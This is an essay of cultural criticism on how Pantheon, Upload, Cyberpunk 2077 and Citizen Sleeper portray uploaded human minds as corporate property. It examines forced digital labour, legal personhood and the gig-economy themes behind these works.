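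"Slaves" may be too strong for some of them. Silverstein told Eric Molinsky, who makes the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that the writers thought any government would need a volunteer who was "all in". The American recruit is a former astronaut, and Bubbleblabber's review, *Pantheon “The Gods Will Not be Slain”*, describes her as a woman trying hard to get away from her family. The Chinese uploads look less like volunteers. One is a former prison warden who ran a scheme for earning virtual gold in online games, and another is a political prisoner from his jail who took part in it. The writers thus included forced digital labour that needs no uploading, then had the state upload the warden and the prisoner to the same team.

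The conflict brings down all three original workers. Laurie wants to tell the world that uploads exist. Chanda fears that humans would then exterminate them, so he sinks the floating server farm Laurie runs on. David dies fighting Chanda but manages to broadcast Laurie's message. Caspian accepts control of Logorhythms to shut it down and has its servers unplugged, which may kill Chanda. Pope then tells him the company's real plan. He says the Earth can't support humanity for much longer, so everyone will have to move into the cloud, and an upload must govern it. Caspian replies that he would have trusted only David with that, and David is dead. Pope tells him that the company kept a copy of David.

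So the files that Pope handed over in the second episode freed only one copy of David. Logorhythms still had another and could start it whenever it had a role to fill, this time as a ruler. To do so, it could rely on consent that David had given, while dying, to something else.

In the second season the public finds out about uploads. PopMatters' *Pantheon’s House of High-Tech Mirrors* summarises what follows: mass hysteria, a shutdown of the global internet, programs that hunt uploads down, and congressional hearings at which companies and a senator try to suppress the truth. Pope asked whether a company can own an upload, but politicians now ask whether uploads are real (one senator thinks they are a hoax) and whether the authorities should allow them to exist. Two of the state-owned uploads, a British researcher and an Iranian scientist, meet in secret on a simulated train. The Iranian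 scientist complains about their governments more as a soldier would than an employee: "They have convinced us that we need to fight for them."

The sides also no longer divide neatly into human owners and uploaded property. Logorhythms, which had frozen the brain of its founder, Holstrom, now uploads him, and Chanda ends up opposing him. Before long people are uploading by choice, and after a twenty-year jump there are billions of uploads. Silverstein told Freethink that the second season also explores a machine tax, to help society adjust if automation replaces a great many jobs. He was referring to the jobs of people with bodies. Uploads entered the story as exploited labour, but by this point human workers have to compete with them.

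The last scenes take place 117,649 years later. Maddie, long since uploaded, runs countless simulated worlds, hoping to get back her father, Caspian and her son. PopMatters treats this as human consciousness reaching a cosmic scale. But if the people in those worlds are conscious, as the series has led viewers to assume, then Maddie is making and running minds for her own purposes without their consent. She does it out of love, whereas Pope acted for profit, and that surely matters to how we judge her. It makes less difference to someone living in a world she is about to discard.

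### What Ken Liu had already written

Silverstein took the premise from three stories Liu wrote for *The Apocalypse Triptych*, a set of anthologies published in 2014 and 2015. Molinsky's podcast includes a reading from the first, "The Gods Will Not Be Chained", in which Maddie and her mother confront Waxman. That story already contains most of the corporate crime in the series. Logorhythms encoded only the patterns of David's mind that it connected with circuit design, and its lawyers wrote in a memo that this know-how belonged to the company. The resulting algorithm was faster than David had ever been and "never got tired". Maddie accuses the company of wanting her father to go on making money for it after he died.

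The lawyers' memo is the cleverest part. Liu was a software engineer and then a consultant on technology lawsuits before he turned to writing, and he evidently knows how such an argument would begin. An employer can own the circuits an engineer designs, but it ordinarily can't keep his ability to design more, which leaves with him when he changes jobs or dies. The scan lets the company keep that ability, and the lawyers treat it as though it had always been company property. In the series, Pope makes the cruder claim that the company owns David's whole mind.

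The two versions also differ over how much the company knows. In the story, Waxman says that he made the decision, and doesn't mention that David agreed. He and his colleagues deliberately left out language, hoping to avoid copying anything that made David a person. When the algorithm made strange mistakes, they loaded more of him to correct them and unintentionally revived him. He couldn't speak, so he wrote to his daughter in emoji. In the series, David chooses the scan, and the company adds his emotions to get more work out of him. Silverstein and his writers thus made the company guiltier for what it does after the scan, although their David is more willing to undergo it. Chanda's captors are guiltier still, because they use his feelings knowing that he has them.

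Liu's version makes it easier to think about where the wrong begins. Simulating a dead man's sense of circuit layout might be no worse than keeping his notebooks, but imprisoning the whole man is plainly monstrous. Waxman went from one to the other by small repairs, so the reader has to decide at which of them he should have stopped. The series mostly skips this problem. As Molinsky points out, its uploads keep the personalities they had in life, whereas the change in Liu's stories is rougher. Liu told Molinsky that he doesn't think uploading the brain alone would capture a whole human being, because so much of our mood comes from the rest of the body, including the microbes in the gut.

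Companies aren't always the villains in Liu's cycle. In the third story, according to the blog post *Day 525* (2025), a new firm called Everlasting searches the remains of the networks for pieces of the uploaded "gods" after the wars have died down. But *Staying Behind* (Liu, 2020), first published in 2011, begins in a world where most people have already uploaded themselves and the holdouts fear that the uploaded will take their children. Uploading in this story is a kind of mass desertion, and nobody in the opening is made to work. *AMC Greenlights Pantheon Based on My Stories* (Liu, 2020), an announcement Liu reposted on his website, lists it among the stories behind the series. The later episodes, with their voluntary uploads and divided families, are closer to it than to Waxman's confession.

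According to the Encyclopedia, the main additions are Caspian and Holstrom. Silverstein had been working separately on an idea about a cloned boy whose life other people had arranged for him, and saw that it would fit. After an AMC executive mentioned that the network was open to animation, he decided to make an hour-long animated drama for adults and looked for a story to suit the format. He hadn't set out to make anything about labour or uploading.

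### Overwork, or uploads?

Silverstein described his work on the material to Molinsky as "writing about death". He said that death defines us, so the interesting questions come from removing it, and that because this was television he cared first about relationships and family. He called the tone "Rainbow Mirror", meaning *Black Mirror* with the good side left in, such as a family getting its father back. He told Freethink he was a "techno-realist" and that people need to ask how a technology can work for most of them. Liu told Molinsky that the stakes are the same for one person as for the whole species, because the question is always what it means to be conscious.

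In *AMC Plus’ Pantheon is a haunting hyperproductivity nightmare*, his 2022 review for The Verge, Pulliam-Moore wrote that at a time when people talk about "quiet quitting" (doing no more than the job requires), a show about firms that turn workers into "hyperproductive automatons" is less far-fetched than it ought to be. He stressed that both companies want profit rather than world domination. Telltale TV's reviewer similarly found Chanda's loop uncomfortable because viewers recognise their own economic system in it.

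Much in the series supports them. The prisons are offices. The worker produces a normal day's output, worries about his mother, and never reaches the end of the task. His employer takes an interest in his emotions because it has found that emotional people get more done, and the work slowly destroys his mind. Almost all of this could describe a bad job in 2022. Even Chanda's kidnapping begins with a boss's familiar resentment at losing his best engineer.

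But the review also says that the most arresting thing in the series is how people help and harm one another with the same technology, and it spends far longer on Maddie's grief than on work. Some of the emphasis may come from which episodes critics had seen. Slant Magazine's *Pantheon Review* mentions that critics received four episodes in advance, and those include Chanda's loop and David's office. If Pulliam-Moore was writing from the same four, he saw people mostly at work, before the series turns mostly to war, hiding and decisions about whether to upload. Herring's *What happens when tech outpaces ethics* describes the series as an unusually deep treatment of uploading itself, from the old puzzle of whether a copy is still you to the effects of uploading on world politics.

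The uploads' resistance also fits Herring's reading better. They don't ask for pay, shorter hours or better conditions, and after they escape, they mainly dispute whether they are still human. Laurie tells humanity "We are you", while Chanda calls the uploads "our kind". That dispute would be pointless if the uploads were only stand-ins for office staff, since nobody doubts that office staff are human. Pope's spare copy of David doesn't fit the office-staff reading well either, because employers can replace a worker only with someone else.

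*Pantheon* is therefore better read as a show about uploads, with a strong strand about work in its first half. This reading makes a considerable difference to what viewers might learn from it. Somebody who sees Chanda as an overworked employee can pity him without any view about digital minds, and may finish the episode thinking mainly about their own job. To see an upload as a victim of labour abuse, a viewer has to take the loop literally and think that a person is inside it.

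The series then makes Chanda, its clearest victim, hard to defend. Telltale TV's reviewer expected the anxiety of his story to fade as he gained control, and looked forward to that. In the next episode, Chanda hacks into the systems of Prasad's home and starts a fire that kills Prasad and his whole family. He later starts an arms race and sinks Laurie's servers, and it is much later that he begins fighting for peace between the two kinds of people. The fan who runs Sanctuary dedicated the entire site to him, but a notice at the bottom of the essay says the site doesn't endorse what he did.

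## Upload: a paid afterlife in which the dead are property

The companies in *Pantheon* upload people for their labor. In *Upload*, the law bars uploads from taking jobs until the end of the third season. Horizen makes its money by charging living people for the uploads' existence, since the uploads can't earn money themselves.

### How Lakeview works

After a crash in 2033, Nathan Brown has to choose between an operation that might kill him and a scan that will. His girlfriend, Ingrid Kannerman, wants the scan, offers to pay for it, and hurries him ("just sign the thing, okay?"). He accepts Horizen's terms of service on a hospital gurney, and the scanner destroys his head. His cousin later finds out that he hadn't been dying.

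Bhargava's *Upload*, a book chapter about the first season, describes who controls what after that. The account usually belongs to a living partner or relative, who has to keep paying for the dead person to keep existing. Nathan can turn a dial to change the weather outside his window, but a coffee of his choice is an in-app purchase. His "angel", a living customer service worker called Nora Antony, can put him to sleep or wake him by sliding a stylus. She can also open the files that hold his memories, and anyone with the right access can corrupt or delete them. When another resident, Luke Crossley, turns on privacy mode to take a shower, Nora's boss bypasses it.

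The poorest residents, the "2 Gigs", live on a lower level and get two gigabytes of data a month. Thinking uses data, and a resident who runs out freezes until somebody pays. One boy can read only the five free pages of a Harry Potter book. Nora tells Nathan that Horizen couldn't keep improving its technology without premium fees, and adds, "it's called capitalism". Dylan, a boy who fell into the Grand Canyon, has spent six years in a twelve-year-old's body because his family can't afford to let him grow up.

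A frozen upload presumably feels nothing and won't notice the gap when he restarts, but he loses his part in other people's lives. At the end of the first season, Nora tells Nathan that she loves him, but he has run out of data and can't answer, and she leaves to go into hiding. Ingrid then buys him another gigabyte, which he uses up saying a single word.

Nathan's dependence on Ingrid becomes clearer with each episode. In the third, she threatens to delete his account if he won't do what she wants. In the fourth, *Vogue* interviews the couple about their modern romance, and he realises that "now she literally owns me". By the fifth, he complains that he is her "plaything", because she decides what he buys, wears and eats. She later tells a support group that she is thinking of freezing him until she can join him. His mother tries to get him out by taking him to look at afterlives she can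 afford, a trip he can make only because a living person carries him on a hard disk. None of them is nearly as good as Lakeview, and when Ingrid hears about the trip she says, "he's my property".

Ingrid loves Nathan in her own way, and without her money he would be dead. But even a kinder girlfriend would have the same powers over him. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Nathan's position is similar, because he has to consider Ingrid's mood before he says anything, even when she makes no threats.

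### From copyright to servitude

The legal scholars Marinotti and Lubin think existing law could produce this arrangement with very little change. Their JURIST article, published in May 2021 when only the first season was out, begins with copyright.

The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human created it. Some countries are more willing to protect machine-made work, but they give the rights to whoever uses the machine. In 2020 a court in Shenzhen gave the Chinese company Tencent the rights in stories that its Dreamwriter software had produced. Nathan would object to being compared with Dreamwriter, since he tells Nora's father that both of them are simulations, one on silicon and one on "a computer made of meat". Under the law in the series, Horizen still owns the golf shots, pranks and prose that its residents produce.

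Marinotti and Lubin next consider contracts of adhesion, which are standard forms that the stronger party offers take-it-or-leave-it. In California, they write, surprise and unequal bargaining power are not enough to defeat such a contract. The terms must also be "substantively" unconscionable, meaning overly harsh or one-sided. But a court that doesn't regard an upload as a person won't count his mistreatment as harshness towards anyone, so the terms stand. The upload also can't sue if Horizen breaks its own terms.

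This leaves him with only the account holder to turn to. He is the product Horizen sells her, so he can cease to exist when she cancels. Marinotti and Lubin conclude that copyright and contract law have together unintentionally brought back "a virtual form of servitude". They also note that the human rights activists in the series campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded, not for the rights of uploads. The article describes this as a right to enter "a labor camp and retail shop for consciousnesses". Marinotti and Lubin argue that people should be slow to embrace new digital rights, because they may lose older rights as a result.

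The full article, *The Law Of The Upload* (Marinotti and Lubin, 2024), appeared three years later in the journal *Belphégor*. Its abstract hardly differs from the 2021 argument. It still introduces *Upload* as a new comedy from 2020 and refers to nothing in the two seasons released since.

The copyright step is weaker than it looks. American law gives nobody the copyright in a work with no human author, and anyone may copy it, so the rule can't make Horizen the owner of a golf shot. Horizen has the golf shot because it runs the golf course, and because its terms of service presumably say so. Losing the copyright in a prank is also a small matter for the uploaded man compared with his girlfriend's power to delete him.

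The contract step raises a problem that Marinotti and Lubin come close to when they put "agreed" in quotation marks. Nathan was alive and had rights when he signed on the gurney. If the upload is Nathan, it is hard to see when he lost those rights. If the upload is someone else, the upload never signed anything. Horizen needs the upload to be Nathan so that it can enforce the terms, but it needs him to be someone else when he complains. A court could avoid the contradiction by ruling that the upload is merely a service Horizen provides to Ingrid, which seems to be how she sees it. Nathan's signature would then be irrelevant, because Horizen wouldn't need the consent of what it sells.

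So the argument depends mostly on legal personhood. Once the courts refuse to hear uploads, Horizen can do as it likes with them and hardly needs copyright or a contract.

### The ban on work

"Servitude" normally means being made to work for someone, and the residents of Lakeview do no work in the first season. Marinotti and Lubin themselves note that uploads may not work, make contracts or directly earn money. If a holiday resort filmed its guests playing golf and sold the best footage, the guests could complain about the footage, but they could hardly say that the resort had put them to work. Marinotti and Lubin's article raises forced labour only as a possibility. Nathan tells Nora that he wishes he could have carried on with his job, and she answers, "you're not allowed".

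By the usual definition, then, this isn't labour abuse, except possibly in Nathan's relationship with Ingrid, which has little to do with Horizen. She expects him to be her boyfriend, which means sitting through joint interviews, sympathising with her troubles and having sex when she visits in a virtual-reality suit. She can delete him if he refuses. This would be forced labour if affection were a job, but it is more usually called coercive control, a form of domestic abuse in which one partner takes charge of the other's money, contacts and daily life. Abusers often begin by stopping their partners from earning, and the law already prevents Nathan from doing so. When he decides to break up with Ingrid, he has to borrow money from a friend to live as a 2 Gig.

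Nora gives Nathan no reason for the ban when she mentions it, and Marinotti and Lubin treat it as one more way the law ignores uploads. Judging by later events in the series, it is most likely meant to protect the jobs of the living, since an upload needs no house or food and an employer can copy a good one.

The ban also protects uploads, probably by accident, because a company that can't sell its residents' labour has less reason to make them work. But it leaves them completely dependent on whoever pays. Asylum seekers are in a similar position in countries that don't let them work while officials consider their claims. They live on what others choose to give them, and some turn to illegal work, where they have no protection. The same thing happens to Luke, an army veteran, in the third season. The government stops paying for veterans to stay in Lakeview, and according to Digital Trends'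 *Upload season 3's ending, explained*, he takes a secret telephone sales job in the Grey Market, Lakeview's black market, and gets kidnapped.

### Freeyond and Workload

The second season (2022) bears out Marinotti and Lubin's worry about surveillance almost literally. After anti-technology activists attack Lakeview, Horizen cuts back its residents' right to privacy and develops Mind Frisk, a program that searches their minds and dreams for information to sell. Luke's dreams about Aleesha, his angel, end up on the internet. Nathan and Luke also start siphoning bandwidth from wealthy residents to the 2 Gigs. According to The Review Geek's *Upload*, they siphon cash as well.

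The season's main plot concerns Freeyond, a rival that offers the poor a free afterlife. Freeyond grew out of software that Nathan wrote with a friend before his death. Nathan and Nora discover that it has one branch in New York and one in Los Angeles, but hundreds in swing states such as Pennsylvania and Florida. Uploads can't vote, so each poor person who accepts the offer leaves the electoral roll.

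The third season (2023) reveals that Freeyond kills the people it scans and keeps their drives without ever running them, as part of a plan to get rid of 10,000 voters. According to Snow Watch's *Upload's Final Season Is an Unbelievable Disappointment*, the billionaires behind Freeyond want to win a vote on letting uploads work, which would give them an army of "digital slaves". TheWrap's *'Upload' Season 3 Recap* adds that two of them, Ingrid's father and Nathan's neighbour David Choak, plan to fire many of their employees and use uploads as cheaper replacements. In the first season, the ban on uploads working had looked like a petty restriction on Nathan.

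Holden, a lawyer and Nathan's former girlfriend, represents the victims' families in court, and Aleesha and Luke steal the files that win the case. Each family gets $1 million, and the evidence stays sealed. Lock (2023) notes in *Upload Season 3 Ending Explained* that Holden was acting only for her own clients and that uploads are still not legal persons. The company therefore pays the families for the loss of living relatives. Meanwhile, Nathan and Nora have been returning the victims' drives to their families, but nobody asks the court what the company owes the people on those drives.

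No upload sues Horizen in his own name, and Nathan's arrest at the courthouse shows why that would be difficult. By then there are two Nathans. The first has been "downloaded" into a cloned body that Ingrid had grown for him. The second is a month-old backup, started by an angel who thought she had deleted him by mistake. It lives in Lakeview and still loves Ingrid, who accidentally reveals in her testimony that there are two copies. According to CinemaBlend's *Upload Season 3 Ending Explained*, the law allows only one copy of a mind to run at a time, and Horizen's own security guards arrest the downloaded Nathan as he leaves. He is alive again and plans to marry, but he can't produce valid identification, and Horizen owns his scan for ever.

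Horizen enforces its ban on duplicates by destroying the surplus uploads, so all the harm falls on the people the rule ought to protect. The ban might otherwise have been a good rule, since it would have stopped Logorhythms, for instance, from keeping a spare David Kim.

The season ends with an advertisement. Horizen has renamed itself Betta and is introducing Workload, in which residents spend their days doing clerical jobs. The recaps don't explain how this became legal.

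In the last season (2025), Luke and the Nathan from the backup both have jobs at Workload. Show Snob's *Upload season 4, episode 2 recap* calls the work mind-numbing but notes that it brings in some money, which Nathan and Ingrid put towards a honeymoon. Nathan now has what he asked Nora for in the first season. The job is still uncomfortable, because his employer also owns the computer he lives on and sells him the data he thinks with. Nineteenth-century mining companies sometimes paid their men in tokens that only the company's shop accepted, but a miner could leave town. If Nathan resigns and nobody living pays his bill, he freezes. Because he has so little freedom to leave, Workload is some way towards labour abuse, even though it pays and nobody there is in pain.

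Betta treats its living staff worse. It cancels a round of layoffs and instead offers employees a free upload into Workload, in effect inviting them to die and keep working. Tinsley, a junior angel, comes for the free doughnuts, and Betta uploads her without giving her a choice. This is as clear a case of labour abuse as Vinod Chanda's kidnapping in *Pantheon*, but it takes up only a small part of one episode.

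The other Nathan, whom Betta claimed to have destroyed, is in a secret facility in upstate New York. Betta uploads him again and again into a white room, where he has to answer the same questions, including one about the capital of Florida. This resembles the interrogation of Brandon Wan in *SOMA*, but the repetition wrecks Nathan's mind and body until even uploading can't save him. He dies after marrying Nora in a virtual Montreal.

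Marinotti and Lubin could not have known any of this. Their strongest point, that everything else follows from the lack of legal personhood, looks better than it did in 2021, since the families could sue and the uploads couldn't. Their suggestion that Horizen might force its residents to work had the least support, but it is now closer to what happens on screen. Their account of how servitude would come about fits the series less well. They thought ordinary copyright and contract law would produce it without anybody intending to, but in the series it takes a conspiracy, thousands of planned killings and a campaign to change the law, and copyright plays little part.

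Marinotti and Lubin listed the ban on work among the things that Horizen's residents had lost, but the ban was also the main obstacle to exploiting them. Lifting it without making them legal persons gave the company a workforce that couldn't sue. The activists who demanded uploading for the poor got Freeyond, and Nathan, who only wanted to be useful, got Workload. These outcomes support the article's wider warning about digital rights.

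The series ends without settling the legal status of uploads. The Nathan from the backup gets a body and starts a family with Ingrid, and Snow Watch's critic complains that nobody explains how this became allowed. In the final scene, Nora discovers that a ring her own Nathan gave her holds a scan of him. If she starts it, he will depend on her much as he once depended on Ingrid.

### What the comedy does to the harm

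Bhargava calls the romance in *Upload* a camouflage for satire, and Inverse's *Upload Season 2 ending explained* similarly describes an anti-capitalist thriller packaged as a romantic comedy. Most of the jokes apply a small annoyance of digital life, such as a data cap or a free sample that stops after five pages, to a person's existence. Viewers don't need a theory of consciousness to see at once what is wrong when a man has to stop thinking because he has reached his monthly limit.

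But viewers of *Upload* may be laughing mainly at their own phone contracts. *Pantheon* runs the same risk with Chanda's working day. The risk is greater in a comedy, because the pleasure of the joke comes from recognising the bill.

The comedy in *Upload* makes its premise hard to take seriously for long. Nathan is handsome and quick-witted, he lives in what looks like an expensive lakeside hotel, and the show plays his gory death for laughs. Catholic World Report's *Afterlife 2.0* (2020) found the implications of the series "not that funny", which suggests that some viewers did think past the jokes, though a reviewer for a religious magazine had particular reason to examine a commercial heaven closely.

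Comedy is better than horror at showing how little cruelty the system needs. Nora is kind and comes to love Nathan, but her job is still to operate him with a stylus. Much of Horizen's villainy is cheerful customer service. The advertisement for Betta plays while guards hunt down both Nathans, a sequence that Telltale TV's *Upload Season 3 Episodes 7 and 8 Review* (2023) singles out for praise. The same advertisement tells customers that the old Horizen will live on as a container for lawsuits. Viewers have heard this cheerful tone from real companies, and here they can also see the harm it hides.

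The most direct demands for workers' rights are also played as a joke, and they come from digital minds who aren't uploads. Lakeview's staff are copies of a single artificial character, the "AI Guy", with the face of an actor who sold his likeness. Residents order them about, and Nathan can't stand them. In the third season, according to The Cinemaholic's *Upload Season 3 Episode 3 and 4 Recap*, they start asking for lunch breaks and days off, just as Luke, short of money, learns that people outside Lakeview will pay well for a stolen AI Guy. Luke, an upload whom the law has left destitute, thus has a chance to sell another digital mind. The series could have made more of this ugly situation, but it keeps it in a comic subplot.

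After the third season, The Workprint's *Upload Episode 3×8 Review* looked forward to some commentary on labour law. The last season had only four episodes, largely about weddings, a honeymoon and a rogue AI that absorbs paying residents and kills the 2 Gigs by throwing them into the "torrent". Snow Watch's critic thought that *Upload* had never balanced the seriousness of its world with its promise of comedy. The 2 Gigs are probably the best evidence for that, because they are the poorest people in Lakeview and die in its last crisis, yet hardly any of them has a name.

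## Cyberpunk 2077 and Citizen Sleeper: playing a mind that a company owns

Viewers of *Upload* see Nathan's dependence from outside, usually through jokes. Two role-playing games from the same years bring the player much closer to that kind of dependence. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, which the Polish studio CD Projekt Red released on 10 December 2020, the player's character has a dead man's mind running in their head, on a chip stolen from a corporation. In *Citizen Sleeper*, released on 5 May 2022, the player controls an upload that has run away from the company that made it.

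### Soulkiller and Mikoshi

*Cyberpunk 2077* takes place in Night City, a Californian city-state that the Arasaka Corporation rules in all but name. Arasaka's most feared tool is Soulkiller, a program that copies a person's mind through the implants linking them to the network and destroys their brain. The hacker Alt Cunningham created it. Arasaka kidnapped her, made her build a version for the company, and then used it on her. Arasaka kept the copy of her mind in Mikoshi, its fortress for stored minds. According to TV Tropes, Mikoshi's main access point is directly under Arasaka Tower.

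Her boyfriend, the rock star Johnny Silverhand, tried to rescue her and failed. His nuclear attack on the tower in 2023 gave her the chance to escape into a part of the network where rogue AIs live. Arasaka captured him and used Soulkiller on him too. Characters call a mind in this form an engram. In storage, an engram is what would be called a scan in other stories, and when somebody runs it, it is an upload.

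The player controls V, a mercenary who steals a chip called the Relic from Arasaka in 2077 and has to put it in their own head when its case breaks. The man who ordered the theft then shoots V and dumps the body. The chip brings V back to life but starts to replace V's mind with the one stored on it, Johnny Silverhand's. V can see and hear Johnny as though he were in the room.

So for most of the game the player is the unwilling host of the owned mind, not the mind itself. Johnny is an escaped prisoner who is slowly killing the person he escaped into, though he never chose to. At first the player naturally wants to get him out. The only ones who know how are Arasaka, which made the chip, and Alt, who wants to get into Mikoshi.

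Arasaka also sells a modified version of Soulkiller as a luxury service, "Secure Your Soul", which makes engrams of famous people or anyone who can pay. According to Fandom's *Secure Your Soul*, a fan encyclopedia entry, the clients include politicians, celebrities, religious leaders and businesspeople, and the programme's eventual aim is to put their engrams into new bodies through the Relic. The entry also says that a subsidiary, SYS labs, extracts personality and data from important clients' engrams, and that management considers it vital to keep this from the clients.

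A company that holds a politician's mind can get the politician's secrets without bribing anyone. Arasaka wants from its clients roughly what Simon and Catherine wanted from Brandon Wan, but Arasaka's victims paid to be in the computer, and it steals from them by deceit. Mikoshi is a prison for Alt and Johnny, who never signed anything, and the story treats it as one by building its ending around a break-in. Labour plays little part in this plot. The clearest case of forced work is when Arasaka makes Alt build its version of Soulkiller, while she is still alive in her own body.

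If V sides with Hanako Arasaka, the founder's daughter, at the end of the game, the company removes the Relic, but the damage has already shortened V's life. Arasaka then offers V the service it sells, which is to be stored in Mikoshi as an engram until a new body is available. By then the player knows what Arasaka does with the minds it keeps, but V may have little else to hope for. In the same ending, Hanako's murdered father, Saburo, returns in the body of the son who killed him, so the player has also seen that the service works best for the family that owns the company.

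Other endings let V give the body to Johnny for good. That choice would make no sense if Johnny were only a recording. Before release, Gamepressure's guide to the setting told readers that the man on the chip would not be Johnny, only a digital representation of him, and left the philosophy aside. The finished game doesn't settle the question either, but it lets players decide that Johnny's claim to a life is as good as V's.

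Bullet Points Monthly (2023) contrasts V's terminal illness with the way game heroes usually die and return after a loading screen, which makes death frivolous unless the story gives it weight. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, most of that weight comes from the story. V's decline mainly follows the plot, so a player can delay it by spending fifty hours on side jobs. The heroes of *Citizen Sleeper* can't put off their decline in this way.

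### A copy to work off a debt

Gareth Damian Martin, the only permanent member of the studio Jump Over the Age, designed and wrote *Citizen Sleeper* and explained its premise before release in PC Gamer's *Like most great sci-fi, Citizen Sleeper has something to say*. Somebody in debt signs up to be copied. The copy works in a digital body while the original sleeps, eventually waking up with no debts and some money. The player is the copy, called a Sleeper, "a dead end of a life, meant to be deleted".

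The bargain is attractive to both signers because the company gets a worker and the debtor gets a long sleep. The Sleeper, who does the work, doesn't exist until after the signing, so nobody can ask for their consent. If the Sleeper did consent, because the mind that signed is the mind that woke up in the machine, then the Sleeper should also be entitled to the reward, but they get none of it.

Essen-Arp, the firm that makes Sleepers, also leaves them with little that might help them argue the point. According to TV Tropes, the copying destroys most of the human's memories, and the Sleeper doesn't know whether this is an accident of the process or a way of keeping new property docile. The game never fully explains why the original agreed. The Sleeper works under a contract it can barely remember, and the benefit goes to the original, who is no longer quite the same person.

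Accounts of the contract differ. Michigan Public's radio piece *How the gig economy inspired a cyberpunk video game* (2022) says that the human sold their body to Essen-Arp, in which case no original would be asleep. Damian Martin's own version, in which the original is asleep, deserves more weight, and VideoGamer's *Citizen Sleeper and the Wonders of the Dispossessed*, written after release, also describes the original as sleeping elsewhere. The difference matters morally because a sleeping original profits from every shift the Sleeper works, whereas if the body is gone, the Sleeper is what remains of a person who made a terrible sale.

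Essen-Arp has a legal reason for using copied humans. The game's society strictly bans anything close to a sentient AI, and TV Tropes describes Sleepers as a way round the ban, because the mind in the machine is human on paper. Yet Slant Magazine's *Citizen Sleeper Review* points out that a Sleeper is legally a copy of a person rather than a person, so it has no rights. Like Horizen in *Upload*, Essen-Arp benefits from treating its worker inconsistently, as human to make the machine legal and as property to stop it from leaving.

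The ban also explains why a company would use an uploaded mind in a way that otherwise seems wasteful. Unlike Chanda in *Pantheon*, a Sleeper works at about human speed, in one body that gets hungry. Essen-Arp apparently wants a mind that can work in a mine and deal with whatever happens there. Slant's reviewer adds that the sentience that makes a Sleeper efficient also drives it to run away. Logorhythms discovered the same problem when it restored David Kim's emotions.

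The Sleeper the player controls did menial work at a mining site until it realised that the company had rigged the contract and would never let it go. Ten Sleepers planned an escape. One got out by hiding on a transport ship and reached Erlin's Eye, a half-ruined space station at the edge of corporate territory, where the game begins.

### The drug and the tracker

Essen-Arp still controls the body. Every Sleeper has a failsafe in case somebody steals it or it goes rogue. Without regular doses of a drug called stabilizer, the parts of its body stop tolerating one another and it decays. Essen-Arp designed this decay to keep control of Sleepers, whereas uploads in *Pantheon* decay because of an accidental flaw that the company wanted to fix.

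The Sleeper buys its stabilizer from Sabine, a back-street doctor who gets it through the station's criminal gang and charges a great deal. Sabine turns out to have worked for Essen-Arp and opposed the Sleeper project. The gang's leader turns out to be a corpse that somebody operates remotely through a brain implant, and his contacts in Essen-Arp supplied the stabilizer. The fugitive has therefore been buying a company product with wages from jobs unrelated to the company.

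Damian Martin had a real arrangement in mind, and told Michigan Public about Uber drivers who buy their cars from Uber and pay for them out of their earnings, so that the company that pays them also collects from them. They also mentioned company towns to Vice, and said that turning such a loop into a problem with somebody's body "felt like a natural leap". In the game, the Sleeper no longer earns wages from Essen-Arp but still has to pay to keep its body working.

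A tracker in the Sleeper's body also lets Essen-Arp send people to retrieve it as company property. Ethan, a bounty hunter, arrives first and agrees to leave the Sleeper alone as long as it pays his bar tab. A friendly security specialist can disable the tracker if the Sleeper does some investigating for him first. The Sleeper has to earn the money and do the investigating while its body is failing.

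### Five dice a day

The game divides time into cycles, each about a day. A healthy Sleeper starts a cycle with five dice, all rolled at once, and the player uses them one at a time on actions such as a shift at a scrapyard, an hour behind a bar or a search for somewhere to sleep. A high die makes a good result likely, while a low one on a risky job can cost money or do damage. Low dice are often useful for hacking into the station's network. When the dice run out, the cycle ends, and the Sleeper loses some energy and physical condition. Food restores energy. Condition falls faster when energy is low, and a Sleeper in poor condition wakes up with fewer dice, so it does less and earns less towards the stabilizer that would repair it.

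Damian Martin told PC Gamer that everybody has days when they seem to have "rolled 'all ones'", but that a gig worker has fewer ways of recovering from one. On such a morning, the player has to decide what to do with a handful of ones and twos. In *We are all posthuman*, a 2022 essay for the Australian magazine *Overland*, Daniel Ray compares the dice to the "spoons" in which some chronically ill people count their energy. He also complains about the commute. His Sleeper lived a long way from where it worked, so he spent scarce resources on renting a capsule nearer by, though no quest had told him to.

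Citizen Sleeper works partly by withholding information. Players learn that a Sleeper whose condition reaches zero will have a "breakdown", but not what that is. Vice's interviewer, frightened by the falling condition bar, opened a walkthrough and nearly clicked on the answer, then closed it. He spent his last money on medicine and went hungry into the next cycle. A breakdown only takes a point off one skill, and the story carries on. Damian Martin balanced the game so that most players would never find out.

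The pressure eases towards the end of the game. Vice's interviewer found that food and medicine became much cheaper, and he thought he had earned the relief. According to TV Tropes, many players finish with more money than they can use. This makes the game a rather consoling portrait of precarious work, because it rewards careful players with a security that many careful people in real gig jobs never get.

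### What Damian Martin was writing about

For years Damian Martin worked in London on zero-hours contracts, which let a company call on workers at any time without guaranteeing them any work. They handed out flyers at Piccadilly Circus, kept watch in bars and museums, and tested games for Sega, where hours of looking at 3D images temporarily damaged their eyes. They also remember the friendships that came from finishing work at two in the afternoon or two in the morning, and they based the people on Erlin's Eye on those friendships.

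The game's theme of an owned body comes at least as much from Damian Martin's own experience. They told Vice that the idea of a body that was "not yours" went back to their depersonalisation, depression and gender dysphoria. In Inverse's *How the fight for bodily autonomy shaped 2022's most fascinating video game*, they call the trans aspect the primary one for them and invite players to bring their own relationship with their bodies to the game. They told PC Gamer that the law also decides which humans count as citizens, citing the children of refugees, but denied that the Sleeper was meant as a metaphor for such people. They said the game was meant to explore the "conditions and logics" of such a system.

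None of this is about uploading. When the sequel came out, Damian Martin told Michigan Public (2025) that they are never really thinking about the future and only exaggerate tensions they feel now. They told Sports Illustrated that everybody already knows capitalism is bad, so they aimed to explore what living in it feels like. Some players still took the premise literally. In a personal essay titled *Citizen Sleeper*, Parrish reasons that people would have to accept that a copy deserves the same rights as an individual, and thinks it laughable that they would, given how badly they treat animals. Ray draws nearly the opposite lesson, that all of us are already Sleepers. His argument is about workers with bodies, and an actual uploaded mind would add little to it.

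### Victim and interrogator

In *SOMA*, the player's mistakes frighten Brandon Wan, who forgets them, while the player remembers and does better next time. Players of other games often do something similar by reloading an earlier save until they get the result they want. *Citizen Sleeper* prevents this by saving every minute or so and keeping only the latest state. Damian Martin told Vice that failures had to count as part of the story. The Sleeper has to live with a bad decision, and the player still has to feed the Sleeper the next morning.

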